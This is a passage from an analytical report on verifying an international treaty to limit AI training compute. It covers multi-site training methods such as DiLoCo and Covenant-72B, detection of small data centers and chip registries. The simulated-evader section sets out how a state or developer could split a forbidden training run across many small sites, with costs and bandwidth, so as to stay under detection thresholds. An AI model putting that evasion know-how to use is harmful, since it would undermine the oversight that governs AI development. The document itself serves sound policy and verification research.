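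Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Combining layers can be useful even if each is less reliable than that. If three layers each detect 50% of violations independently, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the chance that at least one layer detects it is 87.5%. With six such layers, the chance is 98.4%.

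This case depends on the layers being independent. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all rely on many people knowing about a violation, so all three would weaken together if only a few people knew. The published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and Baker and colleagues doubt that a group of that size could keep a secret. They acknowledge, however, that a violator might get by with a few carefully vetted people, and that AI systems able to do engineers' work would reduce the number further.

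Suppose that in 20% of cases the violator needs so few people that none of the three layers can detect anything. If each layer still detects 50% of violations overall, it must detect 62.5% of the remaining cases, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

0.8 × (1 − 0.375^3) ≈ 0.76

The combined rate has fallen from 87.5% to 76%, although no layer has become worse on its own.

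| Cases in which a shared weakness disables all three layers | Chance that at least one layer detects the violation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the second and third layers add nothing. More layers of the same kind don't help much either, because if they share a weakness in 20% of cases, no number of them can bring the total above 80%. A layer that fails for a different reason helps more, which is why Baker and colleagues put devices and people in the same system.

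They also point out that a violator will choose the easiest route. A verifier has to check that the declared uses of chips are true and permitted, that declared chips are not used for undeclared work, and that no large stock of undeclared chips exists. The system is roughly as good as the weakest of these checks. If three layers cover the declared chips and only one can find hidden chips, the violator will use hidden chips and face a 50% chance of detection instead of 87.5%.

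Hidden chips matter to the multi-site objection because a network tap cannot measure a chip that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, or building chips and servers that block forbidden work. They think sampling and whistleblowers could still work if a developer split a run across small clusters, but satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites would work less well. Chips already sold lack these safeguards, however, and tracing them all would be hard.

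Their definition of "large-scale" compute use, thousands of high-end chips running for several months wherever they are, also starts above the limits of a strict treaty. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times MIRI's ceiling. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and estimates may be unable to distinguish smaller violations from noise.

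### A verdict on pessimistic assumptions

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a large 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues test the case for verification under conditions that favor its critics. They assume that multi-site training works with almost no loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that. They accept that rules would then have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

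Even so, Harack and colleagues find that states could already verify many kinds of agreement, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, and a limit on training needs such rules. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make these rules verifiable. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. They recommend that governments and others start now on research and policies that would make later verification cheaper and safer.

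The plan relies on cryptographic commitments, short codes that lock in a record of what a computer did without revealing it. Inspectors could later compare the codes with the real data inside a neutral data center that both sides had built and checked. The codes could come from "confidential computing" features already present in some AI chips, or from new devices in the network. A country could guard against shared weaknesses by using both at once, since they would rest on different hardware and a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other.

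Harack and colleagues trust staff-based methods less than Baker and colleagues do. They consider these methods quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. For undeclared sites, they consider satellites and intelligence crucial, but Wasil and colleagues expect both to work less well when a state spreads its compute over many small sites. The report by Harack and colleagues makes a good case that inspectors could learn what known data centers are doing, but it gives much less reason to think they would find a hundred hidden ones.

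### Extending the rules to inference

Defenders answer the inference objection by claiming that a treaty can regulate running models as well as training them. The parties could restrict the links between groups of chips, so that the hardware can run models but is poorly suited to training them. Inspectors could also check what declared chips are doing, perhaps with the power meters and bandwidth monitors that the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks owners could add to existing hardware. If both measures worked, ordinary AI services could continue during a pause without hiding forbidden training, and the parties could limit heavy inference too.

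### What the defenders concede

In 2023, Shavit wrote that researchers had begun to show ways to train large models on consumer chips with slow links, though this would be substantially slower and more expensive. If bad actors could do this, he warned, "we may need to adjust to a different regulatory model". Governments might have to search for data centers, as nuclear inspectors search for undeclared facilities, or regulate the powerful network switches that could connect such chips. His warning is narrower than the multi-site objection because it concerns chips that his scheme does not track. Baker and colleagues agree that networks of thousands of consumer devices would undermine their technical layers and leave only the layers based on people.

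MIRI acknowledges that progress in algorithms could weaken its proposal, so its draft restricts research as well as training. But research is harder to verify, because algorithms take up almost no physical space.

Baker and colleagues go further and doubt that any agreement can prevent violations of a fixed size indefinitely, since chips also get better and more numerous. They think verification should mainly be used to monitor the most advanced systems while societies prepare defenses, and that rules on chip production could give them more time. This aim is more modest than MIRI's, which requires the limit to hold until someone can build superintelligence safely.

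The technology isn't ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research has been done, and experts who advised the UN board disagree about whether hardware checks between rival states are possible. Estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A shift to reinforcement learning might also remove the need for the large facilities and cables that make runs easy to follow, according to Transformer.

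### Five questions of fact

Some of the dispute is about politics and values, such as how much surveillance people should accept. The rest comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. How much communication does training need? If the answer is very little, ordinary internet connections will do, and an evader has no cables to hide.
2. Could someone build a forbidden run from small sites and keep it hidden? This includes getting the chips and keeping everyone quiet, as well as making the computation work.
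3. How far can inference compute replace training compute? The further it can, the less a ceiling on training protects anyone.
4. Can limits on bandwidth allow inference and stop training? They would have to stay effective as low-communication methods improve.
5. Can monitoring tell inference from training on declared chips, even when the owner wants to mislead the inspectors?

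## How much communication training needs

The simplest way to train one model at several sites is data parallelism, in which each node has a complete copy of the model. The copies have to pool their gradients after every batch (the tokens they process between two updates), as they do inside a data center.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by the research organization Epoch AI, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. With 32 bits per parameter and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), typical for a home, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

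The time for one exchange is

T = 2 × N × b / (c × B)

where N is the number of parameters, b the bits per parameter, c the compression ratio and B the bandwidth in bits per second. The 2 is there because each node sends its own gradient and receives the combined one. For a model with 72 billion parameters, 32 bits and 60 Mbit/s, the formula gives 2 × 72 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) = 76,800 seconds, or about 21 hours. With 150-fold compression it gives 512 seconds, under nine minutes.

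A run's total communication time is T multiplied by the number of exchanges. Developers can reduce it by exchanging data less often or sending less each time, and they can also let the chips keep computing while the data travels. Researchers have tried all three methods, separately and together.

### Exchanging less often

Most later work builds on a method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each node train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. One round goes like this:

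1. Every node receives the same copy of the model, with parameters θ_old.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for H steps, without any contact. Node i ends up with parameters θ_i.
3. Each node computes its accumulated change, Δ_i = θ_old − θ_i. This is as large as a single gradient, however many steps went into it.
4. The nodes average their changes to get Δ.
5. An "outer" update treats Δ as if it were one ordinary gradient and uses it to change θ_old. The result is the starting copy for the next round.

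If the outer update only subtracted Δ, the new model would be the plain average of the nodes' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of earlier rounds' updates, so changes in a consistent direction build up. This method worked best of the outer updates the team tried.

In the main experiment, the team trained a small model of 150 million parameters normally for 24,000 steps. Eight nodes then each trained a copy for another 64,000 steps, synchronizing every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same compute and data but needed 500 times as many exchanges. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token under the model's predictions, so lower is better.

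When the nodes synchronized every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, they communicated a twentieth as much and perplexity rose by only 2.9%. Results were about the same whether the nodes trained on similar or quite different kinds of text.

Adding nodes helped much less. Going from eight nodes to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Some of that waste would occur even without distance between the nodes, because ordinary training also gains little from very large batches. A single machine that used the same compute as the eight-node run for more sequential updates reached a perplexity of 14.72, but took eight times as long.

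### Sending less each time

A node can shorten its message by rounding each number to fewer bits (quantization) or by sending only the largest numbers (sparsification). Both methods lose information. With error feedback, each node stores what it left out and adds it to its next message, which recovers most of the lost information.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over the internet with all three techniques. In each round, a node computes

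sent = compress(0.95 × leftover + change)

new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + change − sent

Suppose one parameter changes by 0.3 in every round, and only values of 1 or more are large enough to send. The node holds back 0.3 in the first round, 0.585 in the second and about 0.86 in the third. In the fourth it has about 1.11 and sends it. The steady change still reaches the other nodes, though three rounds late and slightly reduced by the factor of 0.95.

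Lidin and colleagues report a compression ratio of more than 146 "relative to dense gradient communication". They don't give the number of bits per parameter in the uncompressed version, but the rest of their description shows that it is 32. The software divides the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest values from each. Each value takes 2 bits and its position takes another 12, so a compressed chunk takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. An uncompressed chunk at 32 bits per parameter takes 131,072 bits, which is 146 times as much. At 16 bits, which many developers use for gradients, the ratio is 73.

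The ratio of 150 in the transfer-time formula therefore applies to b = 32. Using it with 16-bit gradients would give half the true time.

The ratio also compares only single messages, so it leaves out the reduction in communication from local steps. Covenant-72B's nodes synchronized every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have with 32-bit data parallelism. The same compression and synchronization interval would cut the communication time of Epoch's 671-billion-parameter example from 5,000 years to about 14 months. That is still impractical at 60 Mbit/s, but a link ten times as fast would reduce it to six weeks. The published evidence covers only much smaller models, so it doesn't show whether a model this large would learn well under these conditions.

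### Computing while the data travels

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent, but sends it in bursts. At the end of every round, each node has to send changes for the whole model while its chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of the waiting. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronized them in turn, so that no single message was large. The nodes kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged it when it arrived. They also cut each number they sent to 4 bits.

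They tested this by training a model with one billion parameters on two nodes, with 100 steps between exchanges of the same fragment. After 250 billion tokens the loss, which measures prediction error, was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. The nodes had exchanged 11 terabytes, about 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes for data parallelism. For a shorter run of 25 billion tokens, they estimated 0.88 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), compared with 109 hours for data parallelism.

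In the paper's simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, its method needed links of roughly 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. The required speed hardly rose with model size, because a larger model also takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the transfer.

These links are slow only by the standards of a data center. A 5 Gbit/s connection is more than 80 times as fast as the home upload speed in Epoch's example, and 10 Gbit/s counts as "low-bandwidth" in a related Google study. But all these speeds are below 25 Gbit/s, the speed at which separate machines count as one cluster under MIRI's draft agreement. For a run over such links, an inspector would have to rely on the draft's other test, which is whether the machines work together.

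Streaming DiLoCo still makes every node keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement, so nodes never wait for one another. Each node sends fragments of its model to a central synchronizer, which combines whatever has arrived, gives more weight to nodes that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a node fails, the others continue, and the failed node catches up when it returns.

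One test of Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight nodes, and simulated the hardware failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a version of data parallelism that can also drop broken hardware. Average scores on text benchmarks were nearly the same, 69.8 and 69.7. In separate tests without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

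It also worked on mixed hardware. The team ran four nodes on one generation of Google's chips and four on another, so that the slowest ran 18% behind the fastest, and then added random differences in speed. When the synchronizer took updates from whichever node came first, the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Having it wait briefly for updates from more nodes raised the score to 55.3 without leaving any chips idle.

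According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, the method has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Google wants to use its own data centers better, but a design with a central synchronizer would also suit a government that controls every site of a forbidden run.

### Splitting the model itself

In all these methods, every node needs enough memory for the entire model. During training, the usual optimizer also stores two more numbers for each parameter. At 32 bits per number, a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 1,200 gigabytes before training starts.

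The alternative is to give each node only some of the model's layers. Each node runs its layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next node. The corrections come back along the same chain. The amount of data sent between nodes then depends on the number of tokens and on the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model.

Making a model wider helps a developer who wants to evade verification by decentralizing training. Doubling the width doubles the data each node sends per token but roughly quadruples the computation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. Epoch AI describes this effect in SWARM, a 2023 method for training over unreliable connections. Epoch AI also describes Protocol Models, a method from the company Pluralis Research that compresses activations up to 100-fold. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter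 model this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers.

Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, so if its contributors had split it across a chain of machines, every link would have had to carry 8,192 numbers per token in each direction. At 16 bits per number and 60 Mbit/s, a link could handle about 460 tokens per second, and training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take 76 years. With 100-fold compression it would take nine months, or less with several chains working in parallel. Splitting the model could therefore be practical, but only with compression that researchers have tested on models about a ninth of its size.

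### What infrequent contact costs

A training run across many sites can lose time in two ways. First, chips sit idle while they wait for data, though the methods above have mostly solved this for links of a few gigabits per second. Second, and less visibly, copies of the model drift apart when they train alone, and their average may be worse than any of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to walkers descending two parallel valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them. The chips stay fully busy, but the model learns less from each FLOP.

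The best measurements of this loss come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models of nine sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, which used one, two, four or eight copies of the model that synchronized every 30 steps. All runs at a given model size used the same number of tokens, and the team searched for the best settings at all but the two largest sizes. The table gives the loss compared with data parallelism.

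| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Even these small differences in loss take a lot of compute to make up, because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. In the data of Charles and colleagues, loss falls roughly as C^−0.048, where C is the compute, so a developer needs about 23% more compute to make up for a 1% higher loss. By that conversion, training with eight copies takes 2.2 times the compute at 35 million parameters, but only about 1.26 times at 2.4 billion.

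Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that eight nodes need 1.5 times as much compute as one. If compute grows by that factor with every eightfold increase in nodes, 64 nodes need 2.25 times as much as one, and 10,000 nodes need about 6 times as much. Epoch presents this as a naive calculation, and there are good reasons not to rely on it.

The estimate extrapolates from data on one to eight copies to a range more than a thousand times as wide, and it ignores the size of the model. In the table, the penalty shrinks as models grow, which suggests that a factor of 6 is too high for a very large model. But the penalty may not keep shrinking. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each number of copies, and the curves imply that four copies should have overtaken data parallelism by the time models reached 10 billion parameters. In the actual run at that size, four copies were still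 0.3% behind. The team had predicted the settings for that run instead of searching for the best ones, so imperfect tuning may explain why the result fell short.

The choice of formula matters even more. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for loss in terms of model size and number of copies, and tested each on held-out results. The simple power law, which is closest to Epoch's rule, was the least accurate. The most accurate formula puts the number of copies in an exponent, where a change from 8 to 10,000 would have an enormous effect. Formulas that nearly agree at eight copies can therefore give very different answers at 10,000, and the team left open which one is right.

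A developer can also divide the work only so finely. Each Covenant-72B node processed about 393,000 tokens per step. With 20 nodes, 1.1 trillion tokens last about 140,000 steps. With 10,000 such nodes, they would last only 280 steps, or fewer than ten rounds of synchronization, and no known method trains a good model in so few updates. Each node would have to process far fewer tokens per step, which would make its changes noisier. None of the experiments by Charles and colleagues came close to these conditions.

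Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a model of the losses that also includes compression and the gap between exchanges. It relies partly on the same data, so it is not an independent check, but it shows how much the estimated losses depend on the assumptions. The figures are the compute needed relative to a single site.

| Nodes | Epoch's rule | Rahman's model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 101 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
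| 625 | 3.5 | 6.6 |

The disagreement between Epoch's rule and Rahman's model hardly matters for a strict treaty. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would need about 45 days by Epoch's rule, or 70 by Rahman's model, to match what one site could do with 10^24 FLOP. Without losses they would need 18. An evader could accept either delay. The disagreement matters much more for someone trying to train a frontier model on thousands of small nodes, since a 20-fold penalty would probably rule that out and a 3-fold penalty would not.

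### What people have trained over the internet

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit messages, on up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each. Epoch AI reports that the nodes alternated between 38 minutes of training and seven minutes of synchronization. Lidin and colleagues report 8.3 minutes for synchronization. With either figure, the transfer-time formula implies connection speeds between 300 and 400 Mbit/s, several times faster than a typical home upload.

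Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much. Its developers called it the largest run of its kind. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and at least 70 participants did in total, with no more than 20 contributing to any one round. A scoring system tested whether each contribution improved the model and discarded those that didn't.

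The next table compares these runs with models trained in ordinary data centers. The FLOP counts use the 6ND approximation. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short text.

| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
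| Llama 2 7B | Data center | 8 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 (65B) | Data center | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as data-center models of similar size, such as Llama 2, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to get more out of the same compute. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data also make the comparison loose. Covenant-72B's progress stalled after about 110,000 steps until the team made the outer updates smaller. Training over the internet does not always succeed. Consilience, from Nous Research, scored no better than guessing on MMLU despite using about five times the compute of INTELLECT-1.

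The reported speed of Covenant-72B is harder to accept. Lidin and colleagues say that nodes trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 Mbit/s and downloads to 500 Mbit/s. But one compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to upload at that speed. Each node also downloaded every other node's update, which with 20 nodes would take another ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. If they really are in megabits, the chips would have been busy about 62% of the time instead of the reported 94.5%. Training would still be workable at that rate, but it would waste computing time.

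Download time also increases as the network grows, because every additional node adds another update for all the others to download. With 100 nodes, each node would spend 52 minutes per round downloading updates at 500 Mbit/s. A central server could average the updates and send back one result, as Decoupled DiLoCo does. But different nodes send different parameters, so the average would contain more parameters than a single node's update and compress less well.

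All of these runs are small compared with frontier training runs. In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls within the range it gave. Epoch also found that the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen because it expects volunteer networks to run out of chips before they run out of bandwidth.

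That forecast is less reassuring for a treaty's inspectors than for a regulator of frontier companies, because a government can buy chips and doesn't have to recruit volunteers. Covenant-72B, which was trained in public over the internet on strangers' hardware, also already used about half the compute allowed under the strict ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has published a careful measurement of how the learning penalty grows beyond a handful of nodes. The closest is a test by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, who raised the number of nodes from 4 to 16 for half of a run's compute. The average text score of their 2-billion-parameter model changed by at most 0.1 points. This is encouraging for multi-site training, but it doesn't show how large the penalty would be with hundreds of nodes for a whole run.

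To settle the matter, researchers could train the same model on the same number of tokens with 1, 8, 64 and 512 copies, searching for the best settings each time. They would repeat this at several model sizes, with and without heavy compression, and calculate how much more compute each version needs to match a single site. They could do all of this in one data center, because the question is how well the copies learn when they rarely communicate, and software can limit communication even between machines in the same building.

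Testing this would not take very much compute. A run with 2.4 billion parameters and 48 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 20 days on a single H100 at 40% of its rated speed. A hundred such runs would give a first curve at that size. A few runs at 10 billion parameters, each taking about a year on one chip, would show whether larger models still lose less performance. In early 2025, the Streaming DiLoCo paper already called work on scaling the number of copies at a fixed token budget "most needed".

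Epoch's rule predicts a penalty of 1.5 at eight copies, 2.25 at 64 and 3.4 at 512. If the measured penalty stayed well below these values and kept shrinking as models grew, inspectors could not count on inefficiency to prevent evasion of even a high compute threshold. If the penalty rose much faster than predicted beyond 64 copies, an evader would need fewer, larger sites, which are easier to find.

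## Whether a forbidden run could be built from small sites and stay hidden

Even with the losses researchers expect from multi-site training, a hundred exempt clusters could exceed the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement within a few months. The most detailed study of whether an evader could do this in secret is by Rahman, who works at MIRI and was looking for weaknesses in its proposal.

### The simulated evader

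Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who wants to train a large model while a regulator actively searches for illegal runs. The regulator monitors internet traffic, power and water use, and satellite and heat images, and inspects suspicious buildings. The developer therefore keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the most the draft agreement allows without registration, and connects the sites over the internet at 100 Mbit/s. Rahman simulates only pretraining, because it is the hardest stage to split across sites.

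The developer has about two years. This limit comes from an older formula for the longest training run that makes sense:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. If a run takes longer than T, someone who starts later with better technology and more money will overtake it. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty, Rahman assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%, which gives

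T = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.0 years

A treaty that slows down AI progress therefore also makes slow violations more worthwhile, because the secret model takes longer to become obsolete.

An evader may still want to finish sooner, since every extra month gives inspectors another chance to find the run. Rahman writes that even a six-month run would pass the thresholds by wide margins. That can't be true of the cheapest setups in his results, which only just reach their targets in two years. His efficiency figures imply that an evader would need about ten sites instead of two to pass 10^24 FLOP in six months, though the hardware would still cost less than $10 million.

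### What the money buys

The simulation starts with the number of operations that the chips perform and reduces it in two steps. The first step accounts for the losses from splitting the run:

single-site equivalent = operations performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Each factor accounts for one source of loss, and a lower value means a larger loss. η_H covers synchronizing only occasionally, and is about 0.91 for a model with 250 billion parameters that synchronizes every 50 steps. Compressing the updates causes little loss (η_comp is 0.99). Drift between copies of the model causes the largest loss, with η_rep ranging from 0.90 down to 0.15. The last factor, η_act, applies only if the evader splits each copy of the model between sites and has to compress the data that passes between the parts.

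The second step reflects the quality of the result. A small site has limited memory, so it can hold only a model of limited size. When an evader adds more sites, the extra compute mostly goes into training this model on more text, although a developer with one big data center would have used it to train a larger model. Rahman multiplies by a factor χ for this mismatch:

quality-adjusted compute = single-site equivalent × χ

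The table gives Rahman's cheapest setup for several targets. The prices include chips, servers and networking equipment, but not buildings, electricity or staff. The column for operations performed shows his single-site figures divided by η.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware | Operations performed | Single-site equivalent | Quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's ceiling) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
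| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row is the most worrying for a strict treaty because two rooms with 32 chips in total are enough to exceed MIRI's ceiling, with almost no loss in model quality.

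Large runs lose far more. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets a model about as good as one trained in a single data center with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the raw figure. That equals the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, and is about a third of the estimate for GPT-5. Better training methods would make the new model stronger than the original GPT-4, but the quality-adjusted figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that multi-site training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models".

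Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for modest mismatches, because developers often train a small model for longer on purpose to make it cheaper to run. But in the 10^26 run, the model gets 51 times the ideal amount of text. If the ideal is the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 180 billion parameters would need more than 180 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 had. Rahman writes of "tens of trillions" of tokens, but the figures in his table imply well over a hundred trillion. He assumes that the evader has enough fresh text, and admits that repeating text would make the model worse.

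It is also unclear whether the prices are for performing a given number of operations or for getting a model of the quality expected from them. Legal thresholds count operations, regardless of the quality of the model. By that count, the 625-site run exceeds California's threshold for $441 million instead of $3.8 billion. The headline costs therefore overstate the cost of exceeding a threshold at the upper end. They also understate the cost of getting the model one would expect from that much compute.

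The $3.8 billion cost also depends heavily on slow connections. The 4,706 sites perform only about as many operations as the 625 do, although there are 7.5 times as many. In this setup, each copy of the model is split between two sites that have to exchange data constantly, and the chips apparently spend most of their time waiting. Rahman estimates that the 10^25 run would cost $31 million at 100 Mbit/s and $13 million at 1 Gbit/s. A government with good connections might therefore pay much less than he estimates for the largest run as well.

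All these results extrapolate from small experiments. Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to tests with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters. He says he extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. A pessimistic assumption about the loss from compressing data between the parts of a split model would halve the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites. The scaling law behind χ could also be wrong in either direction. Rahman still expects his main finding, that split runs can exceed existing thresholds, to hold. This is very plausible for the two-site run, since Charles and colleagues measured no loss with two copies at 10 billion parameters, but nobody knows whether it is true for thousands of sites.

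### Looking for buildings and looking for chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a site can get before each method of detection fails. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment is the kind hospitals and supermarkets have on their roofs. At 100, the whole site fits into a 12-meter container. They cite a test in which software for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

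Electricity records are little better at revealing small sites. A load of 100 kilowatts is normal for a mid-size business, and there are millions of those. A site with 16 H100s would draw only about 16 kilowatts, as much as a dozen households.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the limit gets lower. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones remain effective at lower limits because the verifier already knows that those chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and an evader with a site that large would hardly need to split the run. But they rely on a single published analysis for the 10,000 figure, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than outside researchers can.

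If sites are too small to find, inspectors have to start from the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this approach, partly because multi-site training lets many data centers act as one. They doubt that a treaty could safely exempt small data centers, since several with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

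The best public data on how many of the world's chips inspectors could account for come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates who owns the leading AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration would help inspectors, but a significant minority belongs to "Other" owners, for whom Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown.

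From these data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the chips in this last group too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The chips' owners are easier to identify than their locations. Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers buildings that house only about 15% of the chips.

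The million unexplained chips would be enough for 13 runs the size of Rahman's largest, which has about 75,000 chips across 4,706 sites. To rule out even one such run by counting chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the world's 20 million chips. Ruling out the two-site run would require accounting for all but 31 chips, which no census could achieve.

These comparisons are a worst case because they treat every unaccounted-for chip as hidden. Most of the million probably belong to ordinary businesses that no researcher has had reason to ask. Governments could require owners to declare their chips, then compare the declarations with Nvidia's sales records and customs data. Any chips still unaccounted for would be scattered among many owners, and an evader would have to gather them unnoticed. If new chips are tracked from the factory, the hidden stock can only shrink as old chips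 fail, though better algorithms would let an evader do more with each remaining chip.

### Measures against small sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures, separately for private evaders and for states:

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
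| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman rates no measure above "medium" against a state, and his ratings are his own judgments rather than test results. He argues that the recommended measures together would make split runs detectable again, but he doesn't estimate how likely detection would be.

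A chip registry would require owners to report every AI chip they hold, sell or scrap. It would be especially useful against split runs, which need more chips because they waste compute. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded challenge, and a quick reply would prove that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. It would also be suspicious if many chips stopped replying.

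Today's chips can't do this, and Rahman says that many cannot be upgraded. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure add-on processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. But somebody has to find a chip before attaching an add-on to it, so add-ons would help track declared chips but not hidden ones. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras, but this low-tech alternative has the same limitation.

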